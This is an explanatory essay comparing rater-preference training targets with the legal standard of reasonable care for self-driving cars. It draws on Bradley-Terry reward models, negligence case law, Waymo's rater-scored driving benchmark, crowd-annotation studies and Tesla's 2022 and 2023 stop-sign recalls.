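# Should self-driving cars and robots follow rater preferences or the legal standard of reasonable care?

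## What rater preferences and reasonable care each ask of a machine

Machines that move among people, such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones, must constantly choose how fast to go, how much room to leave and when to give way. Their designers need a standard for these choices. One candidate is human preference, where people score or compare possible actions and engineers train the machine to favor those that score well. The other is reasonable care, the conduct that the law expects of a reasonably careful person in the same circumstances. Careless driving tends to score badly, so the two standards mostly favor the same actions, but they can differ in ordinary traffic, such as at a stop sign.

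A car approaches a four-way stop in California. A hedge hides part of the road on the right, but the junction looks empty. *Section 22450* (2024) of the California Vehicle Code requires the driver to stop at the limit line, before the crosswalk if there is no line, or at the entrance to the intersecting road if there is neither. This applies even when there is no traffic. Shouse Law, a law firm, gives the example of a driver who breaks the rule by slowing to 3 mph and rolling through when nobody is around.

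That is the traffic rule, and it is neither of the two targets. A car built to a preference target does whatever its raters score highest. If they find a full halt at an empty junction fussy, the car learns to roll, and if they are sticklers it learns to stop. The sign matters only as far as it matters to them. Reasonable care is about the hedge. A careful driver looks for the cyclist who may be behind it and approaches slowly enough to stop for her. Someone could do all of that at a crawl without quite halting, and someone else could halt perfectly at the line and then pull out without looking. (Tesla shipped software that rolled through such junctions, and recalled it in 2022.)

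### From comparisons to a training target

Engineers use rater preferences when they cannot write down what they want. Most people can pick the better of two drives even though very few could state the formula behind their choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people watch pairs of short clips of an agent moving among obstacles and record which clip they prefer and why. Both clips in a pair have the same start, goal and obstacles, so only the agent's behavior differs.

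From these choices the engineers fit a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each action or clip a single number. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out. Each option has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that a rater prefers option A to option B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

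Suppose the reward model gives the slow roll a score of 2 and the full stop a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula yields 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will prefer the roll. To fit the model, engineers start with the raters' actual choices and adjust the network to make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks the roll adds a penalty of 0.31, while one who picks the stop adds 1.31 and pushes the two scores closer together. If 80 raters in 100 chose the roll, the best-fitting gap would be about 1.39.

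A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two actions' scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero and no score marks an action as careful enough. The model ranks two reckless manoeuvres in the same way as two safe ones. The difference reflects how consistently raters choose one action over the other, and the formula doesn't account for how much is at stake. An 80–20 split over a jerky ride and an 80–20 split over a near miss with a child both produce a difference of 1.39.

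In the last step, reinforcement learning, the driving system tries actions, receives the reward model's score for each, and adjusts to score higher. Engineers can collect new comparisons during training, but between rounds of collection the system optimizes for the reward model's prediction of the raters' approval.

In practice, that prediction is rarely used alone. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a policy to hold course, swerve left or swerve right in 200 invented scenes where braking could not prevent a collision. Raters judged which of two trajectories (the paths and speeds a vehicle might follow) was more ethically appropriate. The researchers gave the preference score learned from these judgments a weight of 0.7 and a hand-written safety score a weight of 0.3. They then checked the policy against a written rule that required harming the fewest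 pedestrians. The policy matched the rule in only 42.5 percent of test scenes, and in about half of the scenes it broke the rule by choosing self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers removed the human feedback. Only two people supplied the comparisons, so noise may account for part of the failure. Still, a policy trained on rater preferences would be expected to follow the raters when they disagree with a written rule.

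Preference targets can also be built without Bradley-Terry. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Li, Ren and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, retrained a planner to drive more aggressively. To find moments where style matters, they sorted records of human drivers taking over from the system into classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". From such moments they assembled 4,489 clips of aggressive human driving. They rewarded the planner for staying close to the path the human had taken, both on average and at the end point. Five professional annotators then compared trajectories in 199 test scenes without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the retrained planner at least as true to the requested style as the original about 75 percent of the time. In one scene, the original planner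 stayed behind people on the road ahead, while the retrained one moved into the opposite lane to get round them.

Human raters may not supply every label. The training data for *DriveCritic* (2025), a model that judges which of two trajectories is more reasonable, includes some annotations by OpenAI's GPT-5.

### Whose preferences

The term "human preference" doesn't specify whose preferences count. Paid raters are the easiest to consult, but they answer only the question researchers give them, whether about ethics or an aggressive style, and they bear none of the consequences. Owners and drivers also express preferences, for example when they take over from the system. Robotaxi passengers don't own the car and mostly want to reach their destination. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers carry much of the risk, but nobody asked the people on the road in Li and colleagues' scene about the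 overtaking. The relevant humans could also include the public, which pays for the roads and elects the legislators who write the traffic rules.

At the stop sign these people want different things. A passenger who is late for work may want the car to roll through, an owner who would pay the ticket may not, and a parent with a pram behind the hedge does not. One person can also hold conflicting views. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bonnefon and others, which found that people favour minimising casualties in the abstract but resist it when they or their families are at risk. A designer who polls citizens about cars in general could therefore build a different machine from one who polls the same citizens as buyers.

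### Negligence and the reasonable person

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under California's model jury instruction, which the law firm Nakase Wade reproduces in *401. Basic Standard of Care*, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. A person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do, or fail to do something that such a person would do. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) specifies that drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, and control the speed and movement of their vehicles.

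The reasonable person is a legal standard that can't be derived from a survey of drivers. As Rane (2024) notes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, the average person may occasionally text while driving, a risk the reasonable person would not take. Courts may weigh custom, meaning what most people do, but they don't have to follow it. Nor do they lower the standard for a defendant who is unable to meet it. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack at the edge of his land despite his neighbour's repeated warnings about fire. The haystack caught fire, and the neighbour's property burned too. The man pleaded that he had not been clever enough to see the danger, but the court held him liable. Rane would apply the same principle to machines, so a developer who knows that a model behaves erratically should not be able to use that behaviour as an excuse.

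Harm alone does not prove negligence, however. CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter, reprints an English judgment about damage done by the frost of 1855. The defendants had prepared for the frosts that experience would lead a prudent person to expect. The 1855 frost was far more severe, so the court found that they had not been negligent. A court applying the same reasoning to a driver asks what the driver could have foreseen on the approach to the junction, regardless of what happened there afterwards.

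How much care is enough? The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had worked on the mooring lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and she sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody aboard knew she was leaking, because her attendant had gone ashore the evening before and had been away for 21 hours. The question for the federal appeals court was whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving her unattended. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, made the answer depend on three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the size *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

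$$B < P \times L$$

Hand applied the formula without figures. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, because the harbour was crowded, crews were constantly moving barges and the January days were short. He also accepted that the attendant must go ashore at times, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, keeps the formula's three considerations as the primary factors in negligence. As reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, they are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

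Perry (2024) gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500. A driver who fails to slow is negligent. Perry then supposes that the bus is full of medical practitioners on their way to a hospital. The delay now costs a further $480 in lost medical services, so the true burden is $530, more than the $500 reduction in harm. Yet the traditional definition of negligence, as Perry reads it, leaves out that $480, and the driver must still slow down. Reasonable care can therefore leave out some people's interests because of how a court defines the burden, just as raters leave out people they never meet.

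### Traffic rules and reasonable care

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. In Rane's example, a ban on driving above 25 mph is a rule, and a ban on driving at excessive speed in bad weather is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard required afterward. California's traffic law contains both. It sets a maximum of 65 mph on most highways, and it also forbids any speed greater than is "reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road (LA County Public Works, *Speed Limits*).

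The requirement to halt at a stop sign is a rule that an engineer can write into software almost verbatim. Reasonable care is a standard. It covers situations that no legislature thought of, but it gives engineers no numerical target, and they learn what it required in a particular case only if somebody is hurt and a jury decides. A learned preference score resembles a rule in that it exists before the car drives, but it varies with the circumstances as a standard does.

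A driver can obey every traffic rule and still breach the duty of care. A car that halts at a stop sign and then pulls out into a cyclist, for example, has obeyed the sign but driven carelessly. The Judicial Council of California cites a 1931 decision that required drivers to anticipate people in the street and keep their cars under control, even when they were within the speed limit. The council's *CACI No. 701. Definition of Right-of-Way* (2023) also requires reasonable care from a driver who has the right of way.

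A driver can also break a traffic rule without being negligent. The same instruction quotes *Byrne v. City and County of San Francisco* (1980), where motorists had acted reasonably and a pedestrian had not looked after her own safety. The court refused to treat a technical breach of her statutory right of way as automatic negligence. Still, a statute can itself define what a reasonable person would do, and courts often treat a breach as negligent unless the driver has an excuse, such as that complying would have been more dangerous. A police officer can ticket a driver for rolling through an empty junction, but a negligence claim requires that someone was harmed.

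### Who is driving

All of this law developed around a human driver, and some automated cars still have one. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and remains the legal driver. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped city in tolerable weather, without human supervision. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was part of a driver-assistance system, while Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, use an automated driving system.

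The same manoeuvre can lead a court to examine different parties, depending on whether a human was supervising the car. If a car with driver assistance rolls past the sign and hits the cyclist, the court first asks whether a reasonably careful person supervising it would have braked. The maker may also face a claim over the car's design, but the court can still compare the human's conduct with the standard of reasonable care. In a robotaxi, no one in the car is driving, so the court must look to the company and ask either whether the product was defective or whether the system drove as a careful human would have.

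## Waymo's driving benchmark scored by human raters

Waymo has published several hundred difficult driving scenes, with the scores that trained raters gave to different ways of handling them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. An end-to-end planner turns camera images directly into a trajectory, without separate modules that detect objects and predict their movements. Waymo's scoring scheme combines rater preferences with legal requirements, because raters must check whether each trajectory is legal.

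### How the raters grade a trajectory

The dataset holds 4,021 scenes of about 20 seconds each, taken from Waymo's logs of both autonomous and human driving. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers accepted roughly 30 percent of those, leaving about 0.03 percent of the original miles. *MTR-VP* (Keskar, Trivedi and Greer, 2025) quotes a figure of 0.003 percent from Waymo's website, but the arithmetic supports the higher figure. The scenes include a scooter rider falling into the road, a flock of birds and complicated encounters at stop signs.

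For each scene, a rater watches the whole recording and picks the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the event is visible. The car has usually just begun to respond in that frame. A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and gives the rater a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three of these to grade. At least one must be appropriate driving, and the others should represent different decisions that may be worse.

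The grading tool draws each candidate trajectory into the scene and shows what the other road users did next, which no driver could have known. A rater can therefore mark a trajectory down because a pedestrian who had been standing still stepped out two seconds later. A court would judge the driver by what was foreseeable at the time.

Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for each major fault: unsafe driving, breaking a traffic law or reacting too late. They deduct 1 point for each minor fault, which can be braking unnecessarily, suddenly or too cautiously, or driving inefficiently, such as hesitating or changing lanes for no reason. If a trajectory has several faults, raters may deduct more at their discretion.

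The following scores are invented to show how the rubric works. Suppose two of the three candidates at an empty stop sign are a full stop and a slow roll. A rater who finds the full stop fussy takes off 1 point for needless braking and 1 for hesitation, which leaves 8. The same rater objects to the roll only because it is illegal and takes off 2 points, so the roll also scores 8.

If each criterion counts only once, the roll can tie with the halt under the standard deductions but never outscore it, because a lawful, safe and prompt trajectory can lose at most 2 points and an unlawful one loses at least 2. The rater also has discretion to deduct extra points, but only for combined faults. Here the halt has two faults and the roll has one, so only the halt can lose an extra point, which would give the roll the higher score.

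The rubric scores traffic rules and carefulness separately. If a hedge hides part of the junction and the car rolls too fast to stop for a cyclist behind it, the car loses 2 more points for safety and its score falls to 6. A car that stops and then pulls out without looking also loses 2 points for safety. However, the standard deduction for a safety fault is 2 points whether the danger is a scraped bumper or a dead child, two risks that Judge Hand's formula would treat very differently. Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, yet a trajectory whose only fault is one of safety would score 8. In practice, raters would probably also deduct points for late reaction in a serious collision, and then use their discretion.

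### From three marks to a Rater Feedback Score

A new planner will produce a trajectory that no rater has graded. Waymo's Rater Feedback Score estimates its mark from its distance to the three graded trajectories. The comparison takes place at two moments, 3 seconds and 5 seconds into the plan. Around each graded trajectory at each moment lies a rectangular trust region, which extends a distance $\tau_{\text{lng}}$ forwards and backwards and $\tau_{\text{lat}}$ to each side. If the plan is $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ ahead of or behind a graded trajectory and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ to the side of it, and raters gave that trajectory the mark $s$, the plan earns

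$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)-1,\ 0\right\}}$$

Inside the trust region the exponent is zero, so the plan keeps the full mark. Outside it the mark falls quickly, to about 32 percent at 1.5 times the permitted distance and 10 percent at twice that distance. The calculation takes the best result among the three graded trajectories at 3 seconds and again at 5 seconds, averages the two, and raises any average below 4 to 4. The benchmark score is the mean over 11 categories of scene, such as construction, cyclists and intersections.

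The size of the trust region depends on the graded trajectory's initial speed. At 11 m/s (about 25 mph) or more, it allows 4.0 m forwards or backwards and 1.0 m sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. Below 1.4 m/s these distances are half as large, and between the two speeds they increase linearly.

On a straight road, a plan that is 1.33 m/s (about 3 mph) faster than the graded trajectory is 4.0 m ahead after 3 seconds, the maximum allowed. After 5 seconds it is 6.7 m ahead, within the 7.2 m allowed. So if raters gave full marks to a car that held a 25 mph limit, a plan at just under 28 mph gets full marks too. A plan that starts at the same speed as the graded trajectory and steadily gains speed relative to it can be more than 6 mph faster after 5 seconds and still get full marks.

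The tolerance also covers some rolling stops. For example, a car approaches the line at 5 m/s, and the trust region allows a gap of 2.75 m at 3 seconds and 4.95 m at 5 seconds. The graded trajectory reaches the line after 2 seconds, stops for one second and pulls away. A planner's trajectory reaches the line at the same time but rolls over it at 3 mph for one second, then accelerates in the same way. It is 1.3 m ahead at 3 seconds and 4.0 m ahead at 5 seconds, so it gets the same score as the full stop. If the raters gave the full stop 10, the rolling stop gets 10, even if they gave a similar rolling stop 8, because the calculation keeps the higher-scoring match.

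The floor also has odd effects. In one of Waymo's own examples, all three graded trajectories turn left, and the planner turns right and scores 4. The supplement to *SUV* (2026), a paper on a planner that generates video, applies the floor only in some cases, and *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies it outside the trust regions. If the floor applies only outside those regions, a plan that closely follows a trajectory graded 2 scores 2, while a plan that resembles none of the graded trajectories scores 4.

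The benchmark compares five seconds of planned movement with the graded trajectories. No car carries out the plans, so the benchmark doesn't test what would have happened next or how other people would have reacted. Xu and colleagues accept this limitation because simulating the cameras realistically would take too many resources.

### What planners have scored

The best result in Waymo's 2025 challenge came from a planner trained on the Rater Feedback Score. In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate 83 hours of recorded driving from Japan and 11 hours from Waymo's dataset. They then applied reinforcement learning on the 479 graded scenes that Waymo had released, using the score as the reward. This last step raised the model's score on the hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.986.

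Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that a reward works best when it matches the final measure. They compare Poutine with AutoVLA, which scored 7.556 after training with a reward for staying close to the logged trajectory. A matching reward plausibly helps, but reinforcement learning added less than 0.08 to Poutine's score, so most of the 0.43 gap between the two systems must come from something else, such as their different training data.

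The same paper plots 19 submissions by their Rater Feedback Score and by their average distance from the path the car took. The two measures are only mildly correlated. WayNet was among the closest to the logged path but scored well below most others with the raters, while HMVLM did the reverse. Imitating recorded driving is therefore a different goal from pleasing these raters. The recorded driving isn't purely human, however, because Waymo's software drove part of the time.

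Rowe and colleagues calculate that the recorded drives also fall short of a perfect 10, scoring 8.13 on the released scenes. Their own model scored 8.12 on the same scenes before it trained on any ratings. In some scenes no trajectory could score 10, because the raters gave even their favorite a lower score. At one crossing with a cable car, the best trajectory received an 8.

Scores have risen slightly since then. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, listed the best published results on the hidden test as of October 2026, with their own ranked first. They used an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, without changing it. The model writes out its reasoning before it plans. They trained a small controller on 120 of the graded scenes, and at each step of the planning it adjusts how strongly the written reasoning influences the trajectory. In November, *SWIFT*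 (2026) reported a result below the October leaders.

| Planner | Score on the hidden test |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | 8.135 |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 |
| NTR, two models combined | 8.046 |
| RAP | 8.043 |
| SWIFT | 8.005 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |

The best score has risen by 0.15 since the 2025 challenge. A minor fault, such as needless braking, lowers a trajectory's score by one point, so the improvement equals about one fewer such fault in every seven scenes. Gains on the released scenes can also overstate how much a planner has improved. In *SWIFT*'s comparison, reinforcement learning raised the score of a planner called SimWAM by 0.30 on those scenes but by only 0.07 on the hidden test.

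Only 1,437 human ratings are public, covering three trajectories in each of 479 scenes. By comparison, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) produced 2.61 million alternative trajectories for about 96,000 scenes. A simulator scored them without human raters, using fixed rules for collisions, staying on the road, comfort and progress.

The Rater Feedback Score is a research metric that Waymo published so that outside teams could compare planners. Its use in the benchmark does not show what Waymo trains its own cars on, or how its robotaxis trade off obeying a stop sign against avoiding a delay. Even the baseline model in Waymo's paper learned only from the public dataset, not from the company's internal driving data.

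### Takeovers as a sign of disapproval

Driver takeovers, which helped teach the planner in the previous section an aggressive style, provide preference data without anyone having to grade the driving. In *Improving While Deployed* (November 2026), Ren, Zeng and colleagues used takeovers to make a planner act earlier. Their system ran on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, supervised by drivers or safety testers. The cars saved the 30 seconds before and after each takeover, which yielded 11,162 usable recordings.

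Takeovers are hard to interpret. Of the raw recordings, 35.8 percent concerned navigation, such as a missed right turn, which has little to do with how carefully the car was driving. Drivers also intervene too late or when the system's plan was fine, and a planner that copies them learns both habits. Supervising drivers are supposed to intervene when the car becomes dangerous, so some takeovers are acts of reasonable care in the legal sense, while others reflect impatience or taste.

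Ren and colleagues dealt with the timing by shifting each human correction half a second to 2.5 seconds earlier. They mixed these shifted paths with variations on the system's own plans and trained a scoring model to rank all the candidates. The model treats the path in the six seconds before a takeover as undesirable. In about a third of the pre-takeover moments they sampled, another candidate scored clearly higher, and they used it as the new training example.

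They then tested the retrained planner in 587 reconstructed scenes from other takeovers. It succeeded in 81.60 percent, compared with 70.87 percent for the original system and 75.30 percent for a version that only copied the drivers. In scenes where another vehicle cut in, copying the drivers made the planner slightly worse than the original. The largest improvement came from correcting what drivers did instead of accepting it as their preference. Success meant a valid plan and no collision with road users, obstacles or curbs, so the test did not measure whether the drivers liked the plan or whether the car obeyed traffic law.

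### What passengers want from a driving style

People might also want a car to drive as they do. In *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023) report that earlier research converged on this view, citing comfort among the benefits. They used written scenarios to test whether speed preferences change with the road, weather and traffic. Engineers have begun to collect data for personalizing cars in this way. For *Drive My Way* (2026), thirty drivers filled in questionnaires about their background and driving history, then drove through demanding traffic situations so a planner could learn how different people handle the same scene.

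One reason for doubt is that sitting in a car feels different from driving it. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) tested the hypothesis that people prefer a driving style significantly different from their own. The researchers recorded participants driving in a simulator and later drove them around in four styles: aggressive, defensive, their own and another participant's. The participants did not know that one of the styles was their own.

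A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), found such a difference. Participants rode along rural roads in varied weather and traffic. They clearly preferred a passive style that cut corners little, accelerated moderately and moved well away from oncoming vehicles, and they rated a replay of their own driving significantly lower. Yusof and colleagues used a questionnaire to class people as assertive or defensive drivers, then had them ride in an instrumented car. According to *Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles*, these participants also preferred the defensive style, although their answers varied with how they drove themselves.

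These results matter for whether a planner should learn preferences from drivers or passengers. A planner that copies a driver's habits may drive more aggressively than the same person would like as a passenger. One that follows passengers' preferences would often look more careful. But researchers usually ask passengers about comfort, which is different from care. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), for example, asked about comfort and naturalness in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*. A careful driver may swerve or brake hard to avoid a fallen scooter rider, even though that is uncomfortable for passengers. Xu and colleagues criticize an existing benchmark for giving comfort too much weight in emergencies.

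### The Reasonable Crowd

For *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Motional, a self-driving company in Boston, showed annotators pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and asked which drive was more reasonable. The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass a test of easy comparisons. Sixty-five people made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs across 92 scenarios.

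The annotators received no list of faults or points to deduct, so any rules they applied were their own. That makes their answers closer to a plain preference than Waymo's marks are. They often disagreed with each other. In 763 of the pairs, more than 90 percent chose the same drive, but in 180 the split was 60–40 or closer. The researchers combined the answers with the Bradley-Terry model to decide which drive the crowd preferred. The median annotator agreed with that result 84.1 percent of the time.

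The study mainly tested whether a ranked list of rules could predict these verdicts. Experts who had not seen the answers wrote a "rulebook" of 14 rules, ranked by priority. Avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, followed by avoiding vehicles and staying on the road. The speed limit and lane keeping came last. Under the rulebook, the better of two drives is the one whose most important broken rule ranks lower. If that rule is the same for both, the drive with the smaller breach is better.

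This simple procedure matched the crowd in 78.9 percent of the pairs it could rank. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because it treats closeness to a vehicle on the left and on the right as equally important. A random forest, a machine-learning model trained on the crowd's answers, reached 82.3 percent, and neither method was far behind the typical annotator.

In one scenario, the only options were hitting a pedestrian or hitting a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, and the rulebook also ranked that option higher. The random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian higher, although it was the more accurate model overall. With any preference target, average agreement with raters can hide a terrible mistake in the cases that matter most.

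The rulebook failed differently in another scenario, where one car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked driving on the correct side above leaving room, so it favored the car that passed too close. All 14 annotators chose the car that strayed. They accepted a small breach of an important rule to avoid a large breach of a lesser one, which a strict ranking doesn't allow. The case would be easier to decide under negligence law, which weighs how much danger each course of action creates.

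In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) applied a larger set of rules to the same data, sorted into groups such as safety, road compliance and predictability. One fixed ranking of the groups matched the crowd's preferences in 80.9 percent of pairs. Letting the ranking vary by scenario raised the figure to between 85 and 86 percent. However, they chose each scenario's ranking to fit the crowd's answers about it, so the higher figure measures how well ranked rules can describe those preferences after the fact, not whether anyone could have predicted the right ranking for a new scene.

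In one of their examples, several pedestrians walk up to the car, and the default ranking favors a lane change to restore the distance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap themselves. Chang and colleagues suggest that people judge a breach partly by who caused it. That is close to a legal idea, and a rule about distance alone leaves it out.

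The dataset cannot answer the stop-sign question because its simulated world has no stop signs. It also has no traffic lights or bicycles, and the weather is always sunny. Annotators found it hard to judge speed from the videos and sometimes could not tell whether a collision had happened. Like any pairwise comparison, theirs could not show whether either drive was careful enough.

### How much of a rating is preference

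A Waymo rater who deducts 2 points for a rolling stop is recording that it is illegal. She may not want the car to stop, and may roll through similar junctions herself. The size of the deduction reflects the preference of whoever decided that an illegal act should lose as many points as two minor faults. If a different company set the deduction at 5 points, the same raters with the same opinions would produce a different target.

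Raters apply their own preferences elsewhere, when they select the three trajectories, decide what counts as hesitation and choose any discretionary deductions. They must also decide whether braking for a stop sign at an empty junction is unnecessary. One rater may reason that the law makes braking necessary and give the stop a 10, while another may deduct one point for braking and one for hesitation. The legal requirement is the same in both cases, so the 2-point difference comes from the raters' preferences.

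The rating therefore mixes legal assessment with preference, and the total does not show how much each contributed. Although safety and prompt reaction are among the criteria, the rating is not a finding of reasonable care, because it deducts fixed amounts for faults and is made with hindsight. Poutine's training reward consisted of the normalized score and a check that the output had the right format. A planner trained on such a reward cannot learn whether an 8 was given to a lawful stop that a rater found fussy or to an unlawful rolling stop that a rater found sensible.

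## Tesla's rolling stops and the 2022 recall

From October 2020 until early 2022, some Teslas could roll through stop signs by design. The feature arrived in a software update for drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving Beta (FSD Beta), a driver-assistance system. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions for a roll. The driver had to have enabled the feature in the settings, and the car then had to meet six more:

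- It was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the junction has a stop sign.
- It was traveling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. At the junction with the hedge, the car would have stopped if it had recognized how much the hedge hid. The conditions seem meant to describe when a careful driver could safely skip the full stop, but California's stop-sign law has no such exception. The feature also served drivers' preferences, since it ran only for those who had chosen it, and people on the crossing roads had no say in that choice.

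Tesla discussed the rolling-stop feature with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on a recall on January 20. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla said all of them had the defect, because the defect was the feature itself. The company knew of no related crashes, injuries or deaths. A software update disabled the feature, so owners didn't have to visit a workshop. Tesla's support page *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the recall as "proactively issued" and doesn't mention the two meetings.

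### Unreasonable risk and illegality

States write traffic rules and their police enforce them. NHTSA regulates vehicles and can require a recall when a vehicle has a safety-related defect. In this context, federal law defines safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in them.

Showing that a rolling stop is illegal would take little more than a video of the car crossing the line without stopping, but showing that it poses an unreasonable risk requires some estimate of how likely a collision is, how bad it would be and how great a burden avoiding it would impose. Illegality and unreasonable risk don't always coincide. Brakes that may fail are a defect even if the car has never broken a traffic law, and a car that can reach 120 mph is not defective just because it can exceed every speed limit in the country.

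NHTSA never had to prove its case in 2022, because Tesla conceded it. Tesla's *Important Safety Recall*, the notice drafted for owners, acknowledges a defect that "relates to motor vehicle safety". Tesla wrote only that entering the junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of collision, and NHTSA's *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), its letter acknowledging the recall, is no more specific about the size of the risk. But an increase in risk is not automatically unreasonable. If it were, any feature that saved time at some small risk would be a defect.

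### The 2023 recall and a fatal crash

A year later, on January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla that it had concerns about how FSD Beta handled stop signs, yellow lights, turn-only lanes and speed settings, and asked for a recall. The agency had tested the software itself. It found an unreasonable risk to safety "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws", as Krisher (2023) reported in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*. NHTSA was therefore treating the software's failure to follow traffic laws as its evidence of risk.

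Tesla and NHTSA described the stop-sign fault differently. NHTSA wrote that the car might enter a junction "without coming to a complete stop", even though Tesla had disabled the rolling-stop feature a year before. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) refers to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", particularly when nobody else is at the junction. That wording implies that the car stops, but perhaps too briefly for some observers.

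Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles that had the software or were due to receive it, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths. Because Tesla agreed to a recall both times, no court decided whether rolling through an empty junction is an unreasonable risk.

In a later investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about every version of Full Self-Driving, including its stop-sign control. The complaints that led to the request include reports of cars driving straight from turn-only lanes, one of the four faults in the 2023 recall.

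On July 6, 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The crash killed the Civic's 82-year-old driver and injured all four people in the Tesla. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. In September 2026, Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, in which Tesla marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

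This crash is weak evidence about the rolling stops of 2020, because Tesla had disabled that feature more than three years before the crash and had meant it to work only when the car detected no moving traffic. It is also unclear from Lambert's headline whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. A driver using basic Autopilot may have to stop the car themselves. With either system, a human was supposed to be supervising, and the car still went past the sign.

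### How often people stop

Tesla warned in 2023 that its software might infringe "local traffic laws or customs". Law and custom conflict at an empty stop sign, because most drivers roll through. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest (1968) observed drivers in California, where the same section 22450 applied. About 15 percent stopped fully when there was no cross traffic. According to *Stop Sign Compliance*, a survey of the research on an Arizona cycling-law blog, another 58 percent rolled through at 2 to 10 mph and 22 percent at 10 to 20 mph. Tesla's 5.6 mph limit would have put its cars among the slower rollers.

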